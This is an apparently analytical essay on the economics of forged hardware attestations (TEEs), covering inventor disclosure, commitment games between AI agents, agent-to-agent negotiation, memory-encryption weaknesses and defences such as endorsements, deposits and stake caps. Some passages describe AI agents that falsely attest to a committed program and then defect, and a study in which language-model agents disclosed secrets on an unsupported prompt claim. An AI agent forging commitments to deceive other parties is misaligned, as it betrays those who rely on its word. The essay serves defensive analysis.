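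In the model, an invention is worth w with an investor's help, and the inventor can earn a fraction a of w alone. Without a TEE, the investor could take whatever the inventor disclosed, so the inventor discloses nothing and earns aw. The paper proves that with a secure TEE, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. The inventor and investor then split the extra value equally, so the inventor gets (1 + a)w/2. For an invention worth $100 and a = 0.5, the inventor gets $75 instead of $50, and the investor gets $25 instead of nothing.

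The paper doesn't assume that a single TEE is safe. It splits the secret among several TEEs from different providers, so that any m of them can reconstruct it together but fewer learn nothing. If m providers conspire, they are caught with probability P and each pays a penalty C. If they escape, each gets w/m. Conspiring doesn't pay as long as

w ≤ mPC/(1 − P)

The right-hand side is the security threshold. The paper estimates it at about $1 billion for five cloud providers, any three of which could together steal the secret. This assumes that a provider caught stealing would lose its whole confidential-computing business, which the paper values at $7.5 billion. It also assumes that a conspiracy of three has a 4.4 percent chance of being caught, because conspiracies attract more attention than separate breaches. If the three breaches were no easier to detect together than separately, the threshold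 would be about $340 million.

When an invention is worth more than the threshold, the inventor discloses only as much as the TEEs can protect. With a threshold of $1 billion, the inventor of something worth $3 billion would sell a third of it this way and keep the rest. The threshold thus limits what an inventor will risk on an attestation, much as the price ceiling limits what a buyer will pay on one. But many inventions can't be divided like this, and the paper notes that just learning something is possible can save a rival years of work. If an invention makes sense only as a whole and is worth more than the threshold, the inventor might disclose nothing.

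The $1 billion estimate also assumes that the thief is a large cloud company. Here the inventor is the receiver, and whoever runs the TEE is the prover. If the investor ran it on its own server, could forge an attestation for $20,000, and faced a 1 percent chance of a $10 million lawsuit, it would have a financial incentive to steal any invention worth more than about $120,000. Splitting the secret among three of the investor's machines would add little protection if all three used the same vulnerable chip. *NDAI Agreements* acknowledges that hardware attacks could undermine secrecy and suggests adding proof that the machine is in a cloud data center.

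Disclosure can still be worthwhile when some investors can forge. In the example with a = 0.5, an inventor who loses everything to a forger does better by disclosing if no more than a third of investors can forge. For an inventor who could earn 90 percent of the value alone, the limit is only about 5 percent. As forgery becomes more common, inventors with the best alternatives stop disclosing first, as in the market for computations.

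Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, treat the TEE more generally as a way to promise to forget. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and show how it could help people sell secrets. It could also speed up bargaining, since a negotiator who forgets past offers can't build a reputation for stubbornness. They mention known attacks on TEEs, but in their formal model the other players see whether someone has taken the pill. Forgery undermines this assumption, because a forger appears to take the pill but remembers everything, and the other side may never find out.

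### Promises that an agent can fake

Agents could also attest to how they will behave. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) warns that agents that can't make credible commitments may have an incentive to deceive or manipulate each other. An agent could make a promise credible by proving that it runs a program that will keep the promise.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, worked out what agents could achieve with perfect tools of this kind. In one of their examples, two countries dispute a territory. The second country could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong, but inspectors who verified this would also discover its weak point, which the first country could then attack. So the second country refuses inspection, and they may fight. It could disclose safely if it could make disclosure conditional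 on the first country's commitment not to exploit what it learned.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each player chooses a device that sees the other players' devices before deciding what to disclose and do. The devices disclose to and cooperate with devices that do the same, and punish the rest. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could get while the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges covered fewer outcomes because it also required that nobody could gain by lying about their type. DiGiovanni and Clifton could drop that requirement because players in their model can stay silent but can't disclose a false type.

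Forgery restores a weaker form of the requirement, under which nobody may gain more than the forgery cost φ by claiming a false type. Suppose a peaceful settlement would give the second country 60 percent of the territory if its army is strong and 30 percent if it is weak. A weak country would then forge the evidence if φ were less than the value of the extra 30 percent. As φ approaches zero, the requirement becomes as strict as in Forges's theorem.

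The check on the other player's device is the second step that fails. In one example, two agents each earn $60 if both cooperate and nothing if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses $40 and the other gains $100. A committed agent runs a program that cooperates only with agents that attest to running the same program. A forger falsely attests to running that program and then doesn't cooperate. The table gives the first agent's payoff, with φ measured against the $100 a forger gains from being believed.

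| First agent | Second agent committed | Second agent forging | Second agent uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | $60 | −$40 | $0 |
| Forging | $100 − $100φ | −$100φ | −$100φ |
| Uncommitted | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If φ is at least 0.4, a forger who meets a committed agent nets no more than $60, so both agents can commit and cooperate. Below 0.4, forging is the best response to a committed agent, so the agents can't both keep committing. Every equilibrium then leaves each agent with an average of $0, the same as if neither could commit. At φ = 0.2, for example, each agent might commit 20 percent of the time, forge 30 percent of the time and stay uncommitted otherwise. Agents would still cooperate some of the time, but victims' losses and the cost of forging would cancel out the gains.

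DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that current AI systems lack the abilities their theorem requires. One obstacle they name is the difficulty of showing that shared source code really governs an agent's behavior. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that having to reveal strategies or source code may be impractical. Attestation could help with both problems by letting an agent prove that it runs a program a trusted reviewer has examined, without showing the code to the other side. But the proof would be only as reliable as the chip's signature.

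*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), enforces an agent's commitments from outside the agent. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds whatever the contract puts at stake. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails. In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a trip. The Airlock holds the family's passport and a €300 fee, and releases the fee only when the agency's agent proves that it has made the bookings and obtained the visa. The agency's agent can't produce a valid proof for booking a hotel below the agreed rating, even if the hotel pays the agency a commission.

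Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold however badly the agent behaves. The family no longer has to trust the agent, but it must trust that the Airlock is running the agreed software, which both sides check by attestation. They write that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties "check what runs, not who runs it". This is risky if the host can forge the attestation. A travel agency could host a fake Airlock that skipped the proofs, kept the fee and copied the passport. If forgery cost $20,000, the agency would have to cheat several dozen families to recover that from the fees alone. Ciliberto and colleagues also describe an Airlock run by a third party that both sides trust, which seems safer for now.

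### Agents that bargain with attestations

Some systems already combine bargaining and attestation. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes agents that run on their users' devices and negotiate insurance premiums and bulk purchases. At the start of a session, the two agents exchange attestations and check each other's measurements against a public registry, which takes 45 milliseconds. They then trade offers for up to ten rounds, each with a cryptographic proof that the price is within the user's private limits. In tests based on public data about medical costs and shipments, 87 percent of negotiations succeeded.

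The attestations are meant to stop either side from running a modified agent that ignores the rules or exploits the other side. But they protect less than they seem to, because each side owns the chip that signs for its agent. The proofs about private limits don't remove Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem either, because a user can enter a false limit and the agent will then correctly prove that its offers stay within that limit.

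Other designs use attestation to decide which agents may work together. Forough and colleagues describe Omega, which treats agents, models and tools as untrusted until it has measured them. They also describe CAEC, which lets programs on Arm processors share protected memory once they attest to each other. In such a system, a forged attestation could give an outsider access to everything the other agents share.

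In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, respond to an attestation when acting as an inventor's agent. Each model answered an investor's questions about ten inventions under four conditions, and another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average score was 0.30 when the models were told in the prompt that there was no TEE and 0.45 when they were told there was one. When they could also call a tool that reported a valid attestation, the average rose only to 0.47. When the tool reported a failed attestation, the average fell to 0.09.

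The averages combine models that responded very differently. A valid attestation raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.24 to 0.64, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.57 to 0.16. All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the bare claim. The experiment used no real TEE, and the tool returned only "true" or "false", so it measured how models react to a reported result rather than how they verify one. Newer models may react differently.

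These results fit poorly with the equilibrium in *NDAI Agreements*, where an inventor's agent reveals nothing without a TEE and everything inside a secure one. They also suggest that a thief might not need to forge anything, since an unsupported sentence in the prompt produced most of the average increase in disclosure. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park gave AI players a confidential place to negotiate and expected more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

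Formulas like the one for v assume that receivers discount an attestation by the right amount, but language models differ in how closely they follow such reasoning. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in an auction where bidding honestly is always the best strategy. One model followed that strategy almost perfectly and the other hardly at all. A buyer's agent would therefore do better to calculate its price ceiling in ordinary code than to let a language model judge how far to trust a signature.

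## Raising the cost of forgery and responding to what remains

A remedy for forgery can raise the forgery cost F, the chance π of being caught, or the loss L that follows. It can also reduce the stake S, the compromised share q, or the number N of false attestations over which F is spread. Hardware engineers mostly work on F, but F matters less than one might expect.

Suppose every seller can forge with $1,000 of equipment and uses it for a hundred deals with a stake of $1,000 each. As before, each signature costs $1, and each deal carries a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity tenfold.

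| Change | φ | Price ceiling as a share of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 51% |
| F ten times higher | 0.20 | 52% |
| N ten times lower | 0.20 | 52% |
| π or L ten times higher | 1.01 | 100% |
| S ten times lower | 1.11 | 100% |
| q down from 100% to 10% | 0.11 | 76% |

A tenfold increase in F adds only $14 to the price ceiling because the forger spreads that cost over so many deals. For a single deal at a stake of $10,000, φ also starts at 0.11, but F now has a larger effect than π or L. A tenfold increase in F raises φ to 1.01, while the same increase in either π or L raises it only to 0.20.

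### Firmware updates and revoked keys

Firmware updates raise F and revocation lowers N. Both depend on the chip maker, which the receiver already trusts. By early December 2026, AMD had issued or scheduled fixes for all three of the year's software attacks on its Infinity Fabric. Shen and Qin note that owners can load new SEV-SNP firmware into a running server, so some fixes can spread quickly. A BIOS change has to wait for a restart.

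*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict rule for receivers. A platform either passes or fails, outdated firmware counts as a failure, and any failure ends trust immediately. The paper also proposes rechecking the running software, every 60 seconds by default. Frequent checks help when an outsider breaks into an honest seller's machine, but they do little against a dishonest seller with a stolen key, who can easily sign a false report for each check.

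### Memory encryption with integrity and freshness

The cheap interposers work because server memory encryption doesn't show whether data is current. According to Intel (2026), its two memory modes both protect against software that reads, alters or replays memory. Against physical attacks, both offer only partial secrecy and no protection from replay. The ordinary mode doesn't protect against physical alteration, and the stronger one gives only partial protection.

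The stronger mode stores a short code with every 64 bytes of memory. The processor computes the code from the encrypted data, its address and a secret key, so a blind change would pass the check about once in several hundred million tries. But old data still passes if an attacker restores it with its old code. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare such memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. The mode also makes honest owners' machines less reliable, because it stores the codes in space that the memory would otherwise use to correct errors.

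To guarantee freshness, the processor must track the latest version of every 64-byte line of memory. A terabyte contains about 17 billion lines, too many for their version numbers to fit on the chip. The usual solution is to keep the numbers in ordinary memory, protect them with a tree of codes, and hold only the top of the tree on the chip. A single read may then require several additional reads. Intel's early SGX chips did this for a small protected area. The Battering RAM researchers say a defense would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

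Programs can protect themselves a little by mixing fresh random bytes into sensitive data at every write, as Intel suggests, so that an eavesdropper sees fewer repetitions. This takes extra storage and doesn't stop an interposer from changing memory or discarding writes. In 2025 the security company Fortanix warned Intel about a possible attack with an interposer that could replay old data, and Intel classed the attack as outside the scope of its protection.

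Freshness would be the cleanest way to raise F because the receiver would not have to trust anyone new. A forger would have to attack the inside of the chip instead of the memory next to it. But neither Intel's nor AMD's server chips provide freshness yet.

### Vouching for who holds the machine

If chips can't resist physical attacks by their owners, a receiver can ask whether the seller has physical access to the chip. Intel addresses this with the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company.

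Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains how a cloud company can endorse a machine as part of its inventory. Every processor has a permanent registration number, and a server generates a Platform Instance Identity (PIID) when it first starts. Intel signs a list of the processors covered by each PIID. The cloud company checks this list against its inventory and signs the endorsement. The buyer's agent checks that the PIID in the seller's quote matches the one in the endorsement. A forger with a key from its own chip can't use another machine's PIID, because the PIID is part of a certificate that Intel signs.

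This mainly lowers q. Suppose forgery is free and 10 percent of sellers can forge on their own machines, but only one in 1,000 can tamper with a machine in a guarded building. By demanding an endorsement, buyers raise the price ceiling in the $100 market from $76 to $97, but they also have to trust the company that signs it.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) leaves receivers to decide which signers to accept. A buyer's agent without a list of accepted signers might accept an endorsement that the seller signed. The format has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Resetting the server gives it a new PIID, which voids its endorsements, but a thief would not reset it. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and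 Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes a data center operator who lets an endorsed machine leave the building. The machine can keep producing acceptable evidence until the endorsement expires or someone updates the inventory.

Intel's tools are new, and the first version could only extract identities, according to a forum post by an Intel moderator, Benny_Intel, in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. By July 2026, Bronk and colleagues could cite open-source programs that also sign and check endorsements. Their specification is still a draft, and the endorsement is sent separately from the quote. *Physical integrity*, which predates the full tools, argues that hosting companies will wait until Intel builds the endorsement into the quote. It found no such mechanism for AMD. Microsoft and Amazon already sign evidence that a machine is theirs, each in its own format.

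The Proof of Cloud Alliance covers cases where the hosting company can't or won't sign. According to zkVerify (2025), which belongs to the alliance, several members check and sign every entry in a public registry that links chips to buildings. The receiver has to trust these members instead of a single company. *Physical integrity* reports that people still verify each processor in person, which won't work for millions of servers, and that the registry couldn't yet be searched.

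The alliance has adopted a cryptographic method as its next level but hasn't deployed it. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) introduces this method, which uses a second security chip, called a TPM. The TPM records the software that the server starts, and the cloud company certifies the TPM's key. The protected virtual machine includes a hash of this key in its own attestation. The buyer's agent challenges both chips at the same time and compares their records. Unlike a POE, the method can also show that the seller hasn't replaced the hypervisor, which matters when a seller rents a whole server and controls its software. Flashbots has a prototype on Google's cloud, but the method requires access to the TPM, which many hosting companies don't give customers.

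### Deposits

A deposit makes L positive even for a seller who can reopen under a new name. In the $100 market with π at 1 percent, a deposit of $9,900 makes a forgery cost as much as the seller could gain from it, even after the seller has recovered F. If a market operator secretly reran one deal in 20 and always recognized a cheaper model, a deposit of $1,980 would be enough.

These figures assume that the seller makes its deals one at a time. A seller that made a hundred at once would have a 63 percent chance of being caught but could lose the deposit only once, so the deposit would have to rise from $9,900 to about $15,600.

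Deposits are cheap per deal for sellers who make many deals. At 5 percent interest, tying up $9,900 costs about $500 a year, which is about 5 cents a deal for a seller with 10,000 deals a year and $5 a deal for a seller with 100.

Proving a forgery is the hard part because the signature is valid. The output can provide one kind of proof. *Physical integrity* notes that if several operators run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result. For language models, the operators would have to fix the random choices in advance and allow for small rounding differences between chips. That allowance makes it hard to prove that an operator substituted a slightly cheaper model.

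Someone can also prove that a key was stolen by signing something absurd with it, as Chuang and colleagues did with their nonsensical measurements. But this doesn't identify the thief, and a technician could steal an honest seller's key and cost the seller its deposit. If an honest seller has a 0.1 percent chance of losing $9,900 in each deal, each attestation costs it about $10 on average. Only the difference between the cost of lying and the cost of honesty deters forgery.

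Blockchain networks call the loss of a deposit "slashing", and *Physical integrity* mentions that some networks already combine slashing with attestation. The receiver then also has to trust whoever holds the deposits and judges the evidence.

### Open chips that resist probing

The most ambitious proposals would make a chip secure even against an owner with physical access to it. *Physical integrity* describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, a group of research projects with this aim. One project is building a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny random differences in its silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy these differences. Another project combines open designs with a way to inspect finished chips without damaging them, so that buyers don't have to trust the manufacturer about what is inside.

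This would raise F and reduce how much a receiver has to trust Intel or AMD, although somebody would still have to inspect the chips. It is years away, because the signing chip is a four-year program and the plan for a complete TEE still needs a feasibility study. A safe key also wouldn't be enough, since DDRop worked without touching the key. An open chip would need memory with freshness protection as well.

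Darkbloom, a more immediate project, runs AI models on ordinary Macs, which store their keys in a separate secure component. *Physical integrity* expresses skepticism about Darkbloom because it relies on macOS, rather than memory encryption, to keep the Mac's owner away from the computation.

### Asking for two attestations

A buyer's agent could also demand attestations from two unrelated chip makers, for example by having the seller run the job on both an Intel and an AMD server. A forger would then have to pay for two attacks. If 1 percent of sellers could forge each kind, and the two abilities were independent, only one seller in 10,000 could forge both. If forgery cost those sellers nothing, the price ceiling would rise from $90.91 to $99.01.

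Many pairs of attestations are less independent than they look. Intel's SGX and TDX have separate quoting enclaves, but the same Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) certifies the attestation keys of both, so a thief who copies that key can forge either kind. Nvidia's GPU attestation also depends on the processor's. Spina and colleagues want the nonces for the processor and the GPU computed from the same inputs, to stop a seller from combining reports from different sessions. But a seller who can forge the processor's report knows those inputs, and so can compute the right nonce and have a genuine GPU elsewhere sign it.

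In *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM*, the blockchain security company Hacken recommends a better pair: Intel's quote and an attestation from the cloud provider. A key stolen from the seller's own server doesn't help forge the cloud provider's signature. But the receiver has to check what that signature certifies. If the provider only verifies Intel's quote and signs the result, one forged quote can produce two valid signatures. Spina and colleagues therefore propose that every attestation disclose whether it relies on the chip maker's root key alone or also on a service run by a cloud company or the chip maker.

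Even with unrelated chips, the multiplication assumes that forgers get their abilities by chance, but a seller who sets out to cheat will try to acquire both. If half of those who can forge Intel's attestations also acquire the ability to forge AMD's, q falls only to 0.5 percent and the ceiling rises only to $93.40. If every forger buys a second set of equipment for $1,000, q doesn't change, and over a hundred deals at a stake of $1,000, φ rises from 0.11 to 0.12.

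The demand also shuts out honest sellers. If 10 percent of sellers lack each kind of chip, and lacking one is independent of lacking the other, 19 percent lack at least one. Silent sellers then get $30 instead of $24 because more of them are honest, and weak sellers who stay silent get the higher price too. If the job involves secrets, they can also be stolen from the second machine.

### Capping the stake

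A receiver can limit what it risks without changing the technology. In the market where running a computation costs 80 percent of its value, all honest sellers stay only if φ is at least 0.775. If a forger pays $1,000 and uses the result once, the stake can therefore be at most $1,000/0.775, or about $1,290.

If the forger uses the result more than once, the limit applies to the combined stakes of all its deals. Buyers would have to share their records, add up the stakes for each chip, and stop after about 12 deals at $100 each. A busy server would reach that limit almost immediately.

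The cap also has to account for equipment that a forger can reuse. After one chip reaches its limit, the forger needs only a new identity. If that requires buying a $5,000 server, the cap for each further chip is about $6,450. But if the owner can reset an Intel server and copy the new key with 15 minutes of work, or $25 at $100 an hour, the cap falls to about $32. Endorsements help because a reset voids the existing endorsement and the owner has to request another.

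Splitting a job into small pieces also lowers the stake, but it strengthens only some deterrents. If a buyer divides a $10,000 job into a hundred pieces and pays after each, the forger still spreads F over the same $10,000. But the forger now risks the penalty on every piece. A 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 is an expected penalty of $100, which is 1 percent of the stake for the whole job and 100 percent of the stake for each piece. Splitting works for computations that a buyer can check piece by piece, but not for a secret that is lost the first time it leaks.

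### Responding less, and testing more strictly

A buyer's agent that can't prevent forgery can still choose how much to adjust its price in response to claims. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) shows that the agent should adjust it less than the claims seem to justify, provided it can commit to doing so.

In a simple version of the model, a seller's claim equals its quality plus some inflation. The inflation grows with the price's response to claims and with the seller's skill at gaming, which buyers can't see. Suppose that if the price rose by a full dollar for every dollar claimed, inflation would have four times the variance of quality. Buyers who can't commit to a pricing rule in advance end up paying 50 cents more for each extra dollar claimed. At that response, inflation and quality vary equally, so on average half of each extra dollar claimed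 reflects quality, and the average squared error in the price is 50 percent of what it would be without any claims. A buyer that commits to 42 cents faces less inflation, and its error falls to 46 percent. Responding slightly less adds almost no error for a given set of claims, because 50 cents was already the best response to them, and it makes every seller's claim more informative.

The promise to pay between $40 and $60 when forgery costs $20 follows the same principle, and it is also tempting to break. Once sellers inflate their claims less, each buyer would like to trust those claims more, and competitors would outbid a buyer that didn't. A marketplace that sets the pricing rule for all its buyers could probably keep the promise. A single buyer's agent could attest that it runs the rule, but the seller would then have to consider whether that attestation was forged.

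Many receivers only accept or reject. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) finds that the best test for such a receiver sets a stricter standard than the receiver needs. It also gives some unqualified applicants a chance of passing, so that they don't cheat.

For example, suppose a buyer wants only sellers with a quality of at least 0.5. Approval is worth $100 to a seller, and faking a score that is too high by d costs $150d. If the pass mark is 0.5, even the worst seller can reach it for $75, so everyone passes. If the pass mark is 1, sellers below one third don't fake a pass because it would cost them more than $100. All the good sellers still pass, though most of them have to exaggerate. Sellers between one third and 0.5 also fake a score of 1 and pass. The buyer can stop them by approving some honest low scores at random, with a probability that rises from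 zero at one third to 25 percent just below 0.5. The buyer then wrongly approves about 2 percent of all sellers, compared with 17 percent without random approval and 50 percent with the lower pass mark.

A stricter standard for attestations wouldn't have this effect, since forging a signature costs the same whatever the seller claims. The lottery alone would be useless too, because at φ = 0.2 the buyer would have to approve 80 percent of honest bad sellers to keep them from forging. The strict standard should instead apply to a test that gets harder to fake as the lie grows, such as difficult questions hidden among a buyer's ordinary requests. A seller that recognized those questions could still route them to the better model, so hiding them matters as much as making them difficult.

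### What networks did after the attacks of 2025

Blockchain networks had to choose a response quickly. The WireTap researchers had used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret seed its machines share. They recommended that networks stop accepting arbitrary operators based on an attestation.

Secret Network did so. Hacken reports that it paused new admissions, drew up a list of approved operators and replaced its secrets. According to *Physical integrity*, operators on Microsoft's Azure cloud can now join without individual approval, because Microsoft vouches for the machine with its signature, while other operators must be on the list or be approved by a vote. Oasis, another network, said the attacks didn't affect it, partly because it already used votes to decide who could join the groups that manage its keys. BuilderNet had always restricted who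 could take part.

Phala first responded to WireTap by turning to newer chips, announcing that it would drop SGX in favor of TDX and Nvidia's protected GPUs. Four weeks after WireTap, TEE.fail defeated both. Phala has since become one of the platforms behind the Proof of Cloud registry.

*Physical integrity* found that every network that published a response either already controlled who could operate its machines or began to do so. None said it would stay open to anyone with a valid attestation. In the terms used here, the networks reduced q and left F unchanged. The paper's author works for Ritual, a company building a network that depends on TEEs, and so has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

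One reader objected that this brings back the trusted third party that attestation was supposed to replace: "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS?" The author replied that today's TEEs fail when the attacker holds the machine, and that a cloud company's endorsement addresses that weakness. Smaller hosting companies could sign endorsements too, so buyers needn't depend on three American firms. The author conceded that a government could still compel whoever holds the machine. Flashbots adds that anyone who uses a TEE in the cloud already trusts the data center not to attack it. An endorsement names the company, so customers can hold it responsible.

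This reply is convincing for rented machines but weaker for sellers who own their servers. Attestation was meant to let strangers trust those sellers without a sponsor, and now an honest seller without one has no convincing evidence to offer. Still, an endorsed TEE requires less trust than the cloud company's word alone. Amazon's Nitro system, for example, has no memory encryption, and its attestations rest entirely on Amazon's signature. With TDX and an endorsement, a cloud company's administrator can't use the known interposer attacks to forge an attestation through software alone, because those attacks require tampering with the hardware.

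An endorser is also useful because it has more to lose than an anonymous seller. If a forgery has a 1 percent chance of costing a large cloud company $1 billion in business, the expected loss is $10 million. For a small hosting company worth $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000, which supports a stake of about $12,900 at φ = 0.775. A buyer's agent should therefore base its cap on both who signed the endorsement and which chip signed the attestation.
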